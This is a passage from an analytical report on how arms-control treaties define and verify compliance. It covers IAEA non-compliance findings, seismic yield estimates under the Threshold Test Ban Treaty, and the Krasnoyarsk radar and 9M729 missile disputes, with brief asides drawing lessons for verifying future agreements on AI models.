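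If inspectors need to see more before they report and the state's information is inadequate, they can request a special inspection under paragraph 73 of the IAEA model agreement, including at places outside the routine programme. Under paragraph 77, the two sides must consult first, and the state must agree to the extra access. If it refuses, the Board can declare access "essential and urgent" under paragraph 18, and the state must then comply at once, even if a dispute is pending. The inspectors still cannot force their way in, so in practice the result is either access or a recorded refusal.

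Non-compliance has no numerical definition, although the steps before a finding rely on arithmetic. No amount of missing nuclear material obliges the Board to find non-compliance, and the Board can do so without showing that any is missing. Goldschmidt found it hard to believe that the meaning was still in dispute more than 35 years after the model agreement. Thirteen years later, Carlson reported that the IAEA still had no accepted definition. He proposes treating non-compliance as a material breach, meaning one that defeats the purpose of the agreement. He grants that vagueness lets the Board deal with complicated cases, but warns that inconsistent decisions could damage the credibility of the whole system.

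The most useful ground for a finding is in paragraph 19, which lets the Board report a state if it concludes that the inspectors are "not able to verify" that there has been no diversion. According to Carlson, the negotiators chose this wording because they doubted that the agency could ever prove diversion. A state that locks out the inspectors therefore gains no legal advantage from the lack of evidence. The Board must give the state "every reasonable opportunity" to offer reassurance, but the state cannot take the finding to arbitration, because paragraph 22 excludes such disputes.

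The clause resembles the rule in the well example, where both pumps stop when no reading arrives. But the pumps stop automatically, while paragraph 19 only permits the Board to act, and a majority must still vote to do so.

### Four countries, five decisions

The Board has applied these rules unevenly. In the table, votes run in the order for, against, abstaining.

| Country | Board's decision | Vote | Report to the Security Council |
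|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea | Non-compliance, 1 April 1993 | 28–2–4 | In the same resolution |
| South Korea | Chairman's statement of "serious concern", 26 November 2004 | None | None |
| Egypt | Chairman's statement, early 2005 | None | None |
| Iran | Non-compliance, 24 September 2005 | 22–1–12 | 4 February 2006 (27–3–5) |
| Iran | Non-compliance, 12 June 2025 | 19–3–11 | 9 September 2026 (23–3–8) |

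The North Korean case moved fastest. In May 1992 the government declared it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium, in a single operation in 1990. Plutonium slowly decays into americium, so the proportion of americium in a sample shows when someone last purified it. The inspectors' samples indicated several operations over several years. American satellite photographs also showed two sites that looked like hidden stores of nuclear waste. On 9 February 1993 the Director General, Hans Blix, requested a special inspection of both. North Korea refused, saying the sites were military, and announced on 12 March that it would leave the NPT.

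The Board made its finding quickly, 51 days after Blix's request, and was probably right. It cited the agency's inability to verify that no nuclear material had been diverted, so it did not need to know how much plutonium North Korea had. The failure came afterward, when the Security Council merely called on North Korea to comply. North Korea suspended its withdrawal from the treaty that June but never allowed the special inspection. It left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

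In 2004 South Korea itself told the IAEA that scientists at a state institute had enriched uranium and separated plutonium, less than a gram of each, without declaring the work. Egypt had failed to declare, among other things, 67 kilograms of uranium tetrafluoride, 3 kilograms of uranium metal and experiments that continued until 2003. Goldschmidt considers both countries' failures clear cases of non-compliance. He compares Egypt with Iran, which had used 1.6 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride to test centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, and several hundred kilograms of other uranium compounds in undeclared experiments. Neither Egypt's nor Iran's experiments involved anything close to 10 tonnes, the significant quantity for natural uranium.

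The Board was judging intentions. Goldschmidt lists real differences between the cases: neither South Korea nor Egypt showed signs of military involvement or a policy of concealment, and both cooperated. He also sees political influence, since South Korea was taking part in talks on North Korea's weapons and the Board had not yet made a finding against Iran, whose violations were far worse. The Director General wrote of "breaches" of the obligation to comply in the cases of Iran and Libya, but only of "failures" to report in those of South Korea and Egypt. The leniency towards South Korea and Egypt may have been fair, but it allowed Iran to point to the inconsistency. Iran also argued that its referral had no legal basis, since the inspectors had never used the word "non-compliance".

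Iran's first case took much longer than North Korea's. On 10 November 2003 the Director General reported that Iran had concealed many of its nuclear activities. The same day Iran told the agency that it would suspend enrichment and sign a protocol giving inspectors wider access. Britain, France and Germany had already indicated that such steps should let the Board resolve the matter, and the Board did not refer Iran to the Security Council. By the following summer Iran had given notice that it would resume some of the suspended work. The Board made its finding in September 2005 but put off reporting it to the Security Council for another four months. *IAEA Safeguards* (Goldschmidt, 2008) dates the Council's first resolution, which imposed no penalty, to July 2006 and the first sanctions to that December, 37 months after the Director General's report.

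The second case began with uranium traces at undeclared sites, which Iran had failed to explain since 2019. UN Geneva's *Atomic watchdog says Iran not complying with nuclear safeguards* (2025) reports the Board's vote of 12 June 2025 that Iran was not complying. Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites the next day, and the United States later joined in. Iran has not let inspectors into the bombed sites since. The UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), a joint statement with France, Germany and the United States, says the Board put off its mandatory report in June, September and November 2025 and again in March and June 2026. Each time the Board wanted to give Iran another chance, but according to the statement the delays brought no improvement.

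In June 2026 the Board invoked the inability to verify and declared access to the sites essential and urgent, in IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). Iran's ambassador replied that the attacks had made safe access "materially impossible", according to Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). That objection is harder to answer than a plain refusal, because Iran did not carry out the attacks. Paragraph 76(d) of the model agreement provides for such cases by requiring a state facing unusual circumstances to promptly work out with the agency another way for the inspectors to do their job. No state had used the provision by the time Carlson wrote. Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026) reports that the four governments answered that the Director General saw no technical obstacle to access.

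ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026) gives Iran's last known stock of uranium enriched to 60% as 440.9 kilograms. That contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, which is more than ten significant quantities, even by the agency's generous measure. The agency aims to detect diversion of such material within a month, but by late November 2026 its inspectors had been unable to verify the stock for seventeen months. The September referral is unlikely to change this soon, because Russia and China opposed it and either can veto Security Council action.

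### Goldschmidt's automatic steps

Goldschmidt wants to give governments fewer chances to wait. Under his 2009 proposal, any special report on a single country from the Director General to the Board would count as a report of non-compliance unless it explicitly stated otherwise. The Board would still be free to decide whether to make a formal finding, but nobody could argue about whether the inspectors had used the right word. He also suggested deadlines for access. When Syria denied inspectors access to suspected sites in 2008, he thought the Board should have given it 30 days, followed by a request for a special inspection.

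The Director General's staff might respond by sending the Board fewer special reports and burying awkward facts in the annual one. Goldschmidt thinks this unlikely, because concealing a breach that later proved serious would ruin the agency's credibility. He adds that a report need not lead to punishment. In 2004, after Libya had admitted to a secret weapons programme and agreed to give it up, the Board reported the country to the Security Council "for information purposes only", and the Council welcomed Libya's cooperation.

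His 2008 proposal concerns what follows a finding. The Security Council would agree in advance, without naming any country, on a sequence of binding resolutions:

1. When the IAEA finds a state in non-compliance and asks for help, the Council gives inspectors temporary rights of access to more places, people and documents. The Director General reports within 60 days on whether the state is cooperating.
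2. If it is not, the Council orders it to suspend enrichment, reprocessing and similar work. The Director General reports again within 60 days.
3. If the state still does not comply, all other states must suspend military cooperation with it.

On this timetable, a defiant state would reach the last step about four months after the first resolution. Goldschmidt argues that if the scheme had existed before 2003, the Board would most likely have referred Iran in November 2003, before Iran had a working centrifuge plant at Natanz. Iran could not have offered cooperation and a suspension as concessions, because the scheme would have required both.

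The argument is plausible, but it assumes that the Board's behaviour would not change. Governments that postponed a report five times when it would have few consequences might be even slower to make a finding that triggered binding orders. A permanent member could also veto the general resolution itself, which the Council has never adopted. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran later prevented a veto from blocking the return of old sanctions by making their return the default, but it applied to only one country.

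## The Threshold Test Ban Treaty: a clear limit that two sides measured differently

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty sets a numerical limit, whereas no figure obliges the IAEA's Board to find a state in non-compliance. The treaty forbids the United States and the Soviet Union from testing any nuclear weapon underground with a yield above 150 kilotons of TNT, roughly ten times that of the Hiroshima bomb. Both governments said they observed the limit from 1976. Through most of the 1980s, the United States nevertheless accused the Soviet Union of probably exceeding it, while seismologists who studied the same signals found a pattern consistent with compliance.

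### A limit without an agreed instrument

Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the treaty in Moscow in July 1974. Timerbaev (2007) recalls in *On the "Threshold" Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76* that their delegations left the yield limit blank in the draft for the leaders to fill in. According to Van der Vink and Paine (1993) in *The Politics of Verification*, the US arms control agency recommended 75 kilotons and Nixon proposed 100. Before the Soviet side could reply, Secretary of State Henry Kissinger raised the offer to 150 because the Secretary of Defense would accept nothing lower. Experts thought that distant seismometers could monitor any of the three limits, so the choice probably reflected how much testing those running the American weapons programme wanted to keep.

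The negotiators foresaw that a test might accidentally exceed the limit, because designers cannot predict a bomb's yield exactly. A test planned for 145 kilotons might produce 155. The Soviet side raised the idea of an allowance for mistakes, and *Threshold Test Ban Treaty*, a history from the Federation of American Scientists, quotes the result: "one or two slight, unintended breaches per year would not be considered a violation". Such a breach would still be a cause for concern, and either side could ask for consultations. This allowance, which became known as the "whoops" clause, excuses a bomb that actually exceeds the limit by a little. It does not define "slight", and it does not cover a bomb that stays below the limit but that the other side's instruments measure as above it.

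The treaty relied on each side's own "national technical means", according to the text that FAS reproduces, which in practice meant seismometers outside the other country. It appointed no adjudicator. Under a protocol, the two sides would exchange geological data and the yields of two tests from each geologically distinct area so that each could calibrate its instruments, but only after ratification. Senators hesitated to ratify because they doubted that anyone could measure Soviet yields, and without ratification the Soviet Union kept the data that would have improved the measurements. The two governments exchanged data in June 1988, twelve years after the limit took effect and two years before the treaty was ratified.

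### From ground motion to kilotons

An underground explosion sends compression waves, called P waves, through the body of the Earth. A seismologist thousands of kilometres away measures the largest ground movement, A, in nanometres, and the length of one wave cycle, T, in seconds, and calculates the magnitude:

magnitude = log₁₀(A/T) + correction for distance

Averaging the results from many stations gives a magnitude for the explosion. A second formula turns it into a yield, Y, in kilotons:

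magnitude = a + b × log₁₀ Y

Analysts have to estimate the constants a and b from explosions whose yields they already know. American analysts knew the yields of their own tests in Nevada and of some French tests in the Sahara, but of hardly any Soviet tests. The constants also depend on the rock. *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study by the Office of Technology Assessment for the US Congress, explains that the rock deep under Nevada is unusually hot, perhaps partly molten, and absorbs much of a P wave's energy. The main Soviet test site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, lies on old, cold rock that transmits the waves well, so the same bomb produces a stronger signal there.

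Khalturin, Rautian and Richards (1998), in *The Seismic Signal Strength of Chemical Explosions*, quote a published formula for each site:

- Nevada: magnitude = 3.92 + 0.81 × log₁₀ Y
- Semipalatinsk: magnitude = 4.45 + 0.75 × log₁₀ Y

Suppose seismic stations record a Soviet test at magnitude 6.1. On the Nevada curve, log₁₀ Y is (6.1 − 3.92) / 0.81 = 2.69, so the yield is about 491 kilotons, more than three times the limit. On the Semipalatinsk curve, log₁₀ Y is (6.1 − 4.45) / 0.75 = 2.20, so the yield is about 158 kilotons, too close to the limit to call a breach.

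American scientists had run into this problem long before the treaty. In 1965 they exploded an 80-kiloton device on an Alaskan island, where the rock also transmits P waves well, and the Nevada formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons. The remedy is to subtract a "bias correction" from the magnitude before using the formula. Because the magnitude scale is logarithmic, changing the correction by a tenth of a unit changes the estimated yield by about a third.

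The bias shifts every estimate for a site in the same direction, while random errors scatter the estimates both ways and can't be corrected. US officials described their method as accurate to a "factor of two", meaning 95% of estimates for a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Even if the bias were corrected perfectly, about half of all tests at exactly 150 kilotons would produce higher estimates.

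### "Likely violation"

Once the limit took effect, the US Air Force centre that monitors foreign tests began reporting Soviet yields well above it. The Carter administration protested in private, and Moscow rejected the claims. In 1977 the centre's scientific panel agreed unanimously that its estimates needed a bias correction. But according to van der Vink and Paine, the panel recommended only about half the correction that the seismic data suggested, because it wanted to be fairly sure of never underestimating a Soviet test. It in effect accepted more false alarms in order to miss fewer violations. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests*, give the official correction as 0.2 and say that the evidence already pointed to at least 0.40 for Semipalatinsk.

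The table applies different corrections to the same signal of magnitude 6.1, using the Nevada formula above.

| Correction | Where it comes from | Estimated yield |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nevada curve as it stands | 491 kilotons |
| 0.2 | US government, 1977 | 278 kilotons |
| 0.35 | Calculations cited by the Office of Technology Assessment, 1988 | 182 kilotons |
| 0.45 | Evernden and Marsh, 1987 | 137 kilotons |

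The government raised its correction several times over the following decade, but the accusations continued. In March 1987 President Reagan reported to Congress that a number of Soviet tests were a "likely violation" of the treaty. Those who suspected cheating pointed to the tests' high magnitudes and to their timing. The largest explosions at Semipalatinsk had grown markedly about two years after the limit took effect, which suggested to them that the Soviet Union had first kept to the limit and then stopped. Others replied that the Soviet Union might have moved its biggest tests there from its Arctic site, and that the size of tests at Semipalatinsk had followed a similar pattern in the two years before the treaty.

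Evernden and Marsh's argument was better because it did not depend on guessing Soviet motives. Explosions also produce waves that travel along the Earth's surface and largely bypass the hot rock under Nevada, so a single formula can convert the strength of these waves into yield for hard rock anywhere. They applied it to 33 Soviet tests and found that the uncorrected P-wave estimates were three to four times too high. A correction of about 0.45 brought the two methods into agreement for Semipalatinsk. Five large tests still came out above the limit, at between 155 and 195 kilotons. Evernden and Marsh thought a slightly larger bias or local differences in the rock could explain the excess, but the tests could also really have exceeded the limit.

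The Office of Technology Assessment examined the whole series of tests rather than individual ones. About 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests had best estimates above 150 kilotons, depending on the method, and roughly as many American tests did when analysts applied the same method to them. One would expect this pattern if both countries tested up to the limit without exceeding it. Administration witnesses called the study flawed but supplied no technical evidence when a congressional committee asked for it. This account comes from van der Vink and Paine, who were hardly neutral. Van der Vink had directed the study, and Paine worked for an environmental group that had set up seismic stations in Kazakhstan.

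The administration also misused the factor-of-two uncertainty. A Defense Department witness told Congress that a Soviet test measured at 150 kilotons might, with 95% probability, be as large as 300. But a 300-kiloton test has about one chance in 40 of measuring 150 or less, and the same chance of measuring 600 or more. A government that cheats cannot choose the direction of the error, and the chance of two such tests both measuring 150 or less is about one in 1,600. This argument applies only to random error. A government that knows its own yields could exploit a bias that its rival has overlooked, although in this case the bias made the Soviet Union appear to be violating the treaty.

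The best assessment came from the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *U.S. Capability to Monitor Soviet Compliance with the Threshold Test-Ban Treaty* (1990). By then, on-site measurements and better knowledge of Soviet geology had lowered the official yield estimates for both past and new tests. The committee ruled out any major violation. It found the record consistent with either full compliance or a few slight breaches, for which it saw no clear military purpose. The seismologists had been right about the supposed large violations, but nobody could determine whether there had been slight breaches. Under the understanding of the 1970s, one or two of these a year would not have counted as violations.

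### A cable beside the bomb

The Reagan administration wanted to measure yields at the test site with a system called CORRTEX. Technicians drill a second hole about ten metres from the one that holds the bomb and lower an electrical cable into it. When the bomb explodes, the shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up, and instruments at the surface record how fast it shortens. A larger explosion shortens it faster. The administration expected the method to be accurate to a factor of 1.3 for Soviet tests above 50 kilotons, so a 150-kiloton explosion would usually be measured at between about 115 and 195 kilotons.

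CORRTEX has its own calibration problems. At yields near the limit, a one-metre error in the distance between cable and bomb changes the estimate by about 50 kilotons. The shape of the bomb's container and the type of rock also affect the result. The method is also intrusive, because foreign technicians must work beside a secret weapon before every test they measure. Analysts at the Office of Technology Assessment argued that a few CORRTEX measurements could calibrate the Soviet site, after which seismometers would achieve the same uncertainty factor of 1.3 without foreign technicians at every test.

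The administration still insisted on CORRTEX. Van der Vink and Paine suspect it did so partly because CORRTEX could not detect secret tests, and a method useless for policing a complete ban would keep the talks away from one. A former Pentagon official wrote much the same in 1988, soon after leaving office. If they are right, the dispute over measurement was partly a dispute over whether to restrict testing further, and better instruments alone would not have ended it.

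In 1988 the two countries tried the methods together in the Joint Verification Experiment, with one explosion in Nevada and one at Semipalatinsk. Each side took measurements at the other's site. According to press reports cited by van der Vink and Paine, CORRTEX measured the Nevada explosion at 155 to 163 kilotons, which made it an apparent American violation. The chief US negotiator said that the yield was clearly below the limit. The Soviet news agency TASS reported that distant Soviet seismometers had put it at 140 kilotons, as planned. Given an error factor of 1.3, all these readings are compatible with a legal test, but the United States might have included a Soviet test with the same CORRTEX readings in its next report on violations.

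Presidents Bush and Gorbachev signed a new protocol in June 1990. It gives each side the right to:

- receive the boundaries and geological details of the other's test sites;
- inspect the site of any test planned to exceed 35 kilotons;
- measure any test planned to exceed 50 kilotons, with CORRTEX-style cables and with seismometers inside the country.

These lower figures trigger inspections rather than accusations, and they make cheating harder. A government hiding a 300-kiloton test would have to muffle its signal to about 35 kilotons instead of 150, and the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence estimated that building a large enough cavity would take years and cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The protocol also protects the host by providing escorts for the inspectors and devices that stop their equipment from recording weapons secrets.

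The Senate approved the treaty unanimously that September, and it entered into force on 11 December 1990. The Soviet Union had carried out its last nuclear test seven weeks earlier.

### Instrument, calibration and tolerance

The parties had almost two years between signing the treaty and applying the limit, enough time to run a joint experiment like the one of 1988 and agree on which waves to measure and which constants to use before anyone had a violation to allege or deny. By 1977, every change to the formula changed the verdict on particular Soviet tests. *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty*, published by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, portrayed that year's correction as a way to make readings of about 300 kilotons count as compliant and avoid a confrontation. Evernden and Marsh thought the same correction was arbitrary because it was too small. The Alaskan explosion shows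 that a correction was needed, but one introduced during a dispute will appear to favour one side.

A single calibration may not be enough even for one site. Ringdal and Marshall (1989), in *Yield determination of Soviet underground nuclear explosions at the Shagan River*, compared 96 explosions in the part of Semipalatinsk where the largest tests took place. They found a difference of about 0.15 magnitude units between the north-east and south-west of that area. On the Semipalatinsk curve, this corresponds to a factor of 1.6 in yield, enough to make a 100-kiloton test look like a 160-kiloton one. Any figure that depends on the conditions of measurement needs similar care, including the losses that two AI developers report for models tested on different texts.

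The tolerance also needs a number with a stated confidence level. In 1974 the "factor of two" covered 90% of readings. Later officials used the same phrase for 95%, and by that standard the original uncertainty was a factor of about 2.5. If the parties accept a false alarm in 5% of tests at exactly 150 kilotons, an error factor of two at the 95% level puts the alarm level for a single reading at about 268 kilotons. A factor of 1.3 lowers it to about 187. The parties must also agree how many alarms justify an accusation, because 200 legal tests at the limit would set off about ten.

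## The Krasnoyarsk radar and the 9M729 missile: exact rules with no judge

In 1983 an American satellite found a huge radar near Krasnoyarsk, in the middle of Siberia, where a treaty appeared to forbid it. A satellite photograph leaves less room for honest disagreement than the faint seismic signals used to estimate the size of underground explosions, but the Soviet Union did not admit the breach until 1989. Thirty years later, a dispute about the range of a Russian cruise missile, the 9M729, ended with the collapse of the treaty that banned such missiles. Both treaties set exact limits, but each made an exception that depended on what a piece of equipment was for, and neither appointed anyone to settle disputes.

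### A radar facing the wrong way

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 barred the United States and the Soviet Union from defending their whole territory against long-range missiles, so that neither could attack first and expect to stop the retaliation. Such a defence needs interceptors and large radars to guide them. The radars take longest to build, so a country that already had them could leave the treaty and add the interceptors quickly. In *Next Steps on Resolving Krasnoyarsk*, a 1988 memo to the US Secretary of State, Nitze and Timbie give this as the reason for restricting radars.

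Both countries also wanted radars to warn them of an attack. Article VI(b) of the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972) lets each country build new early-warning radars only "along the periphery of its national territory and oriented outward". A coastal radar facing out to sea can detect approaching missiles, but it is badly placed to track them inland and guide interceptors towards them.

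A companion document, *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements* (1972), sets a numerical limit for phased-array radars, which steer their beams electronically. A radar's mean power in watts multiplied by its antenna area in square metres may not exceed three million. An antenna of 45 by 37 metres reaches that limit at about 1,800 watts, roughly what a kettle uses. Early-warning radars are exempt if they obey Article VI. Radars "for the purposes of tracking objects in outer space" are exempt wherever they stand and whichever way they face.

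The National Photographic Interpretation Center's *Abalakovo Phased-Array Radar Facility, USSR* (1984) describes the radar near Krasnoyarsk, which stood about 760 kilometres from the nearest border and faced north-east across Siberia. American analysts estimated that construction had begun at least two years before a satellite detected it. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol*, cloud and the long Arctic night had delayed the discovery.

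Anyone with such photographs could measure the radar's location and direction, but could only infer its purpose. Its antennas leaned back at 20 degrees, like those of known Soviet early-warning radars, while Soviet satellite-tracking radars combined antennas at 20, 40, 60 and 80 degrees to cover the whole sky. This was good evidence that the radar was for early warning, but not proof, because a 20-degree antenna fits both early warning and satellite tracking, and no photograph shows what the operators do with the data.

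The Soviet government said that the radar was for tracking objects in space, which would have made it legal. The State Department's *National Security Decision Directive 313* (1988), a set of instructions for American negotiators, lists objections to this claim. The radar could not follow Soviet spacecraft as they entered orbit or landed, satellites in higher orbits would seldom cross its field of view, and other Soviet radars did the job better. These points make the Soviet claim very unlikely, but a government can always reply that it built an inefficient system for a legal purpose.

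According to the same instructions, features visible from space give "only ambiguous conclusions" about whether a radar is for early warning or for guiding interceptors. American officials disagreed about the Krasnoyarsk radar's purpose. The Defense Department stressed that it might become part of a nationwide defence, while CIA officials said it could give warning of an American attack, as The New York Times' *C.I.A. Says New Radar in Siberia Is 'Potentially Quite Vulnerable'* (1986) reported. The charge did not depend on which purpose was correct, because an early-warning radar so far inland was already a breach.

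By the end of 1986, experts on both sides privately agreed on the facts. *The Glasnost tours* (Hoffman, 2010) describes a CIA report from that June that concluded the radar closed a gap in the early-warning network and that its planners had chosen the site to save money and be near transport. In December, Vitaly Katayev, an arms specialist on the Communist Party's staff, wrote in an internal note that the radar contradicted Article VI(b) because its antenna faced inland. The public dispute lasted almost three more years.

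In 1987 the Soviet Union let members of the US Congress photograph the site, and then halted construction. In July 1988 its chief arms control expert, Viktor Karpov, still told reporters that the radar was for tracking "space objects", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility*. He offered to dismantle it if the United States would observe the ABM Treaty for another nine or ten years. A month later, over lunch in Geneva, he told his American counterpart that the radar was in the wrong location. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on their talks records his other offers, which included baffles to narrow the beam and joint US-Soviet operation.

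The United States insisted that the radar be demolished. Nitze and Timbie wanted the antennas and their buildings destroyed, so that rebuilding the radar would take as long as the 1972 negotiators had assumed. Switching it off would have ended its use but left the Soviet Union with a shorter breakout time.

On 23 October 1989, Soviet foreign minister Eduard Shevardnadze told parliament that the station had "directly and openly violated the ABM treaty" (the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Switch Stance, Admit Treaty Violation* (1989)). He said the leadership had needed time to learn the truth. Hoffman doubts this, because two years earlier Shevardnadze had signed a memo proposing to seek American concessions in exchange for action on the radar. The Soviet government probably gave way because Washington refused to conclude a new treaty on strategic arms while the radar stood.

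### What the Standing Consultative Commission could settle

Article XIII of the ABM Treaty set up a forum for complaints, the Standing Consultative Commission. Delegations from the two governments met there in private to discuss compliance and "situations which may be considered ambiguous". The commission had no neutral member, so it could settle a dispute only if both governments agreed.

In the 1970s the United States and the Soviet Union resolved several compliance complaints without a judge. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979) covers complaints under the ABM Treaty and a companion agreement on offensive missiles. In 1973 the United States saw new silos that might have been for extra missiles. The Soviet side said they were launch-control bunkers, and by 1977 American intelligence had confirmed this. In 1976 the Soviet Union admitted that it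 was late in dismantling 41 old launchers. It agreed that no more submarines with replacement launchers would begin sea trials until it had finished, and it kept that promise. The Soviet side complained that the shelters American crews put over missile silos during construction blocked the view from space. The United States said the shelters were only protection against the weather, but it shrank them by almost half and later stopped using them.

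Each of these disputes was easy to remedy, and because the meetings were private, a government could change what it was doing without admitting a breach. When the United States complained that a Soviet air-defence radar seemed to be tracking long-range missiles in tests, the Soviet side denied any breach, and the activity stopped soon afterwards. Sidney Graybeal, a former US commissioner, cited the case as proof that the two sides could resolve a sensitive issue without revealing intelligence sources.

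The ABM Treaty restricts equipment "tested in an ABM mode" but doesn't define the phrase. The Standing Consultative Commission's *Agreed Statement* (1978) defined it with a list of events. For instance, a radar meets the definition if it has tracked and guided an interceptor, whether or not the interceptor hit anything.

Richard Perle, a senior Pentagon official under Reagan, thought such a body useless against real cheating. "The SCC is a technical forum to deal with ambiguities," he told the Los Angeles Times. "The problem is violations." He also argued that the Carter administration had settled its complaints by accepting what the Soviet Union had done. That charge is unfair in the case of the air-defence radar, because the tests stopped, but he was right about Krasnoyarsk. The only adequate remedy there was to tear down an expensive radar, and the Soviet delegation would have had to agree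 that its own country had broken the treaty.

### A missile with a claimed range of 480 kilometres

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The two countries destroyed more than 2,600 missiles under it. The treaty's text, as published by the Reagan Library (1987), defines range in two ways. For a new ballistic missile, which flies most of its path unpowered, range is the greatest distance the missile has flown in a test. For a new cruise missile, which flies like an aircraft, it is the distance the missile could cover before running out of fuel. A rival can observe the first distance in test flights but has to estimate the second.

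The treaty also had an exception for tests, because the navy and air force could keep cruise missiles of any range and engineers often test these from land. Article VII permitted such tests if the launcher was fixed, was used only for testing and looked different from launchers for ground-based missiles. The missile also had to be "not a missile to be used in a ground-based mode", which is a condition about intention.

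In 2014 the United States accused Russia of breaking the INF Treaty with a new ground-launched cruise missile, the 9M729. It did not explain the charge publicly until late 2018, in a briefing published as *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation*. Russia had first flown the missile well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, then less than 500 kilometres from a mobile one. Each flight could have looked legal on its own. To prove a breach, the United States had to show that both sets of tests used the same missile and that Russia meant to base it on land.

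Russia denied everything until Washington published the missile's name, then acknowledged that the missile existed but said its range was legal. On 23 January 2019 it displayed a launcher and a missile container near Moscow. According to Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces' *Moscow shows the 9M729 missile* (2019), officials said that the 9M729 was 53 centimetres longer than the older 9M728 and had a larger warhead but almost the same engine and fuel tank. They gave its range as 480 kilometres, only 4% below the limit, and the older missile's as 490.

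SpaceWar reported that no NATO country attended the display, and SIPRI, a Swedish institute that studies arms control, found it unclear whether the launcher or the container held a 9M729. The American negotiator, Andrea Thompson, had already rejected the offer because a static display could not verify the missile's range (The Moscow Times' *US Rejects Russian Offer to Save INF Missile Treaty* (2019)). She was right, since range depends on how much fuel the missile holds and how fast the engine burns it. A demonstration flight would have had a similar weakness. A flight of 600 kilometres would prove that the missile could go beyond 500, but a flight of 480 would not prove that it couldn't, so Russia would have found compliance hard to prove even if it had complied.

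Brookings' *Russia denies it violates the INF Treaty* suggested an exhibition modelled on the joint nuclear tests of 1988. That might have worked if both sides had first agreed on what to measure, but they never did. The INF Treaty's forum, the Special Verification Commission, met in November 2016 without making progress and again in December 2017, according to a later edition of the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*. Like the older commission, it needed both governments' consent. It did not meet in 2019, and the treaty ended on 2 August of that year after the United States withdrew. Coats thought Russia probably wanted to be free of the treaty's limits. If so, it had much less reason to compromise than the Soviet leaders of 1989, who wanted a new agreement.

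### Evidence the accuser kept secret

The United States had told Russia far more than it told the public, which did not learn even the missile's name until late 2017. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2018) lists what Russia received in private, including the coordinates of the tests, Russia's own designation for the launcher's chassis and the names of the companies involved.

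Disclosing precise details of a test can reveal which sensors observed it and help a government hide the next one. According to Coats, Russia kept demanding more information to learn how the United States had detected the violation. The Diplomat's *Revealed* (2018) suggests another reason for the silence: the violation was less straightforward than many people had assumed. A single banned flight from a mobile launcher would have been simple to allege, but by Coats's account the evidence lay in a combination of tests.

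The secrecy weakened the American case outside the governments that had seen the intelligence. For years Russia could deny a charge that nobody else could check, and once the missile's name became public, Russia could claim whatever range it chose. The American account is still more convincing, because Russia changed its story and, as The Diplomat's *Russia Holds Briefing on Alleged INF Treaty-Busting Missile* (2019) noted, Russia's 2019 briefing did not directly rebut the alleged long flights. But this is only evidence about Russia's behaviour, and outsiders still had no measurement of the missile's range. An adjudicator that both sides trusted could have examined the intelligence in private and published only a verdict. Pause agreements will face the same problem if the evidence about a model is too sensitive to publish.

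### Counting rules

Arms control negotiators have often avoided questions of purpose and hidden performance. Graybeal told the Senate that American planners turned from limiting missiles to limiting launchers around 1966, because satellites could monitor launchers more easily. Under the INF Treaty's type rule, once a launcher has held or fired a particular ground-launched missile, every launcher of that type counts as a launcher for that missile, whatever its owner says it is for.

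START I, the 1991 treaty on long-range nuclear arms, did the same for warheads. In the text reproduced by Equipo Nizkor, each missile of a new type counts as carrying the largest number of warheads it has been flight-tested with. If a country tests a missile once with ten warheads and then deploys fifty of them with four each, those missiles count as 500 warheads under the treaty, though they carry only 200. The count is a crude proxy, but the country can avoid the overcount by never testing with more than four. If it tests with four and secretly loads ten, it must rely in war on a configuration it has never flight-tested.

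Similar rules would have simplified both disputes, but with drawbacks. If Article VI(b) had covered every phased-array radar above a certain antenna size, the 1983 photographs would have been enough to prove a breach, but neither country could have built a large space-tracking radar inland. If the INF Treaty had classified a cruise missile by its longest flight from any launcher on land, the United States would have needed to prove only one long flight, though the proof would still have come from secret intelligence. Both navies would also have had to test their long-range missiles at sea.

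A clear rule can also go unenforced. The 1978 statement bars any radar of a type tested in an ABM mode from being located outside the permitted areas, even if it serves another function. The United States accused the Soviet Union of moving two such radars to an electronics plant at Gomel. The 1988 review of the treaty still ended without agreement on Gomel, because the rule set no default outcome for when the parties disagreed.

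Counting rules also last only as long as the treaty that contains them. New START replaced START I's system in 2011 and counted each nuclear bomber as one warhead, regardless of its load. It expired in February 2026. Satellites can still photograph silos and bombers, but the treaty no longer obliges the two governments to count them the same way.

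## The 1936 naval treaty and the 2015 Iran deal: clauses that work without agreement on a breach

The disputes over the Krasnoyarsk radar and the 9M729 missile lasted for years partly because the treaties attached no consequence to a disagreement. The negotiators of two other agreements expected disagreements and decided in advance what would follow. The Second London Naval Treaty of 1936 released its members from limits on battleships if outsiders rejected those limits or built larger ships. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran allowed a single government to bring back United Nations sanctions unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted.

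### Limits that depended on an absent power

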